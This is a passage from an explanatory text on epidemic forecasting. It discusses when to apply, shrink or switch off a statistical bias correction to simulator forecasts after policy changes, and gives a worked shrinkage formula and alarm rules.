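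Now the government considers an order that would cut contacts to 60% of normal. With the reproduction number lowered to 0.9, the simulator projects that infections will fall to 66% of their current level in four weeks. Adding the old correction lowers the forecast to 27%. The corrected forecast is right if people also give up a fifth of the contacts the order still allows. But if the order mostly bans contacts that cautious people had already given up, 66% is right, and the corrected forecast is 59% too low. Data from before the order fit both possibilities equally well.

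The correction also cannot improve the comparison between policies. Multiplying both scenarios by 0.41 leaves their ratio unchanged, and adding the same number to both leaves their difference unchanged. Any error in the simulated effect of the policy therefore remains, even though both scenarios now look better calibrated.

It is safer to represent the behaviour inside the simulator and run each scenario under several assumptions about how people will respond. In Keeling and Dyson's comparison of the December 2021 scenarios with later data, some scenarios came close to the observed peak and others greatly exceeded it, mainly because they assumed different behaviour.

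Past errors can still help estimate the uncertainty. The mogp-emulator documentation distinguishes learning the actual values of the discrepancy from learning the distribution they came from. Under a new policy, last month's discrepancy of −20 may no longer apply, but the simulator's errors may still typically be about 20 in size. The forecaster can then set the predicted correction to zero and keep the amplitude, which leaves the central forecast unchanged and widens the interval. If the new policy is very different, even that amplitude may be too small.

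### When to apply, shrink or switch off the correction

| Situation | What to do |
|---|---|
| The correction beats the uncorrected simulator and both baselines at this lead time, its coverage is plausible, and nothing important has changed | Apply it in full |
| It helps on average, but the evidence is thin or it often overshoots | Shrink it and widen the interval |
| A statistical model does as well at this lead time | Use the statistical model there, and keep the simulator for longer forecasts and scenarios |
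| The developers have updated the simulator | Switch it off until new hindcasts are ready |
| The reporting rule has changed | Adjust the simulated reporting rate, or set the correction to zero and widen the interval |
| A new variant or policy has arrived | Set the correction to zero, keep at least the old amplitude, and start collecting new residuals |
| The lead time is more than about two length-scales | Set the correction to zero and take the interval from archived errors at that lead time |

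To decide how far to shrink a correction, the team can compare past predicted corrections c with the residuals r that followed. The multiplier that would have given the smallest squared error is

w = Σ c r / Σ c².

If the predictions were −12, −8, 5 and 10 and the residuals were −10, −2, 6 and 3, w would be 196/333 = 0.59, and the next correction would shrink from −12.8 to −7.5. Four weeks are far too few for a reliable estimate, so the team should use all its past origins and shrink an uncertain w towards zero. If w is close to zero or negative, the team should not apply the correction.

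Conditions may change without notice, so the team also needs an alarm. It could suspend the correction when observations fall outside the 95% intervals of two one-week forecasts in a row, both times on the same side. If the intervals are right and the errors independent, this would happen by chance in about 6% of years.

Switching the correction back on takes longer. According to Keeling and Dyson, it took at least four weeks of data to determine the effect of a change in controls in England in 2021. A team could wait at least that long, refit the correction with little or no weight on the older residuals, and compare it with the uncorrected simulator for a few more weeks before using it in published forecasts.
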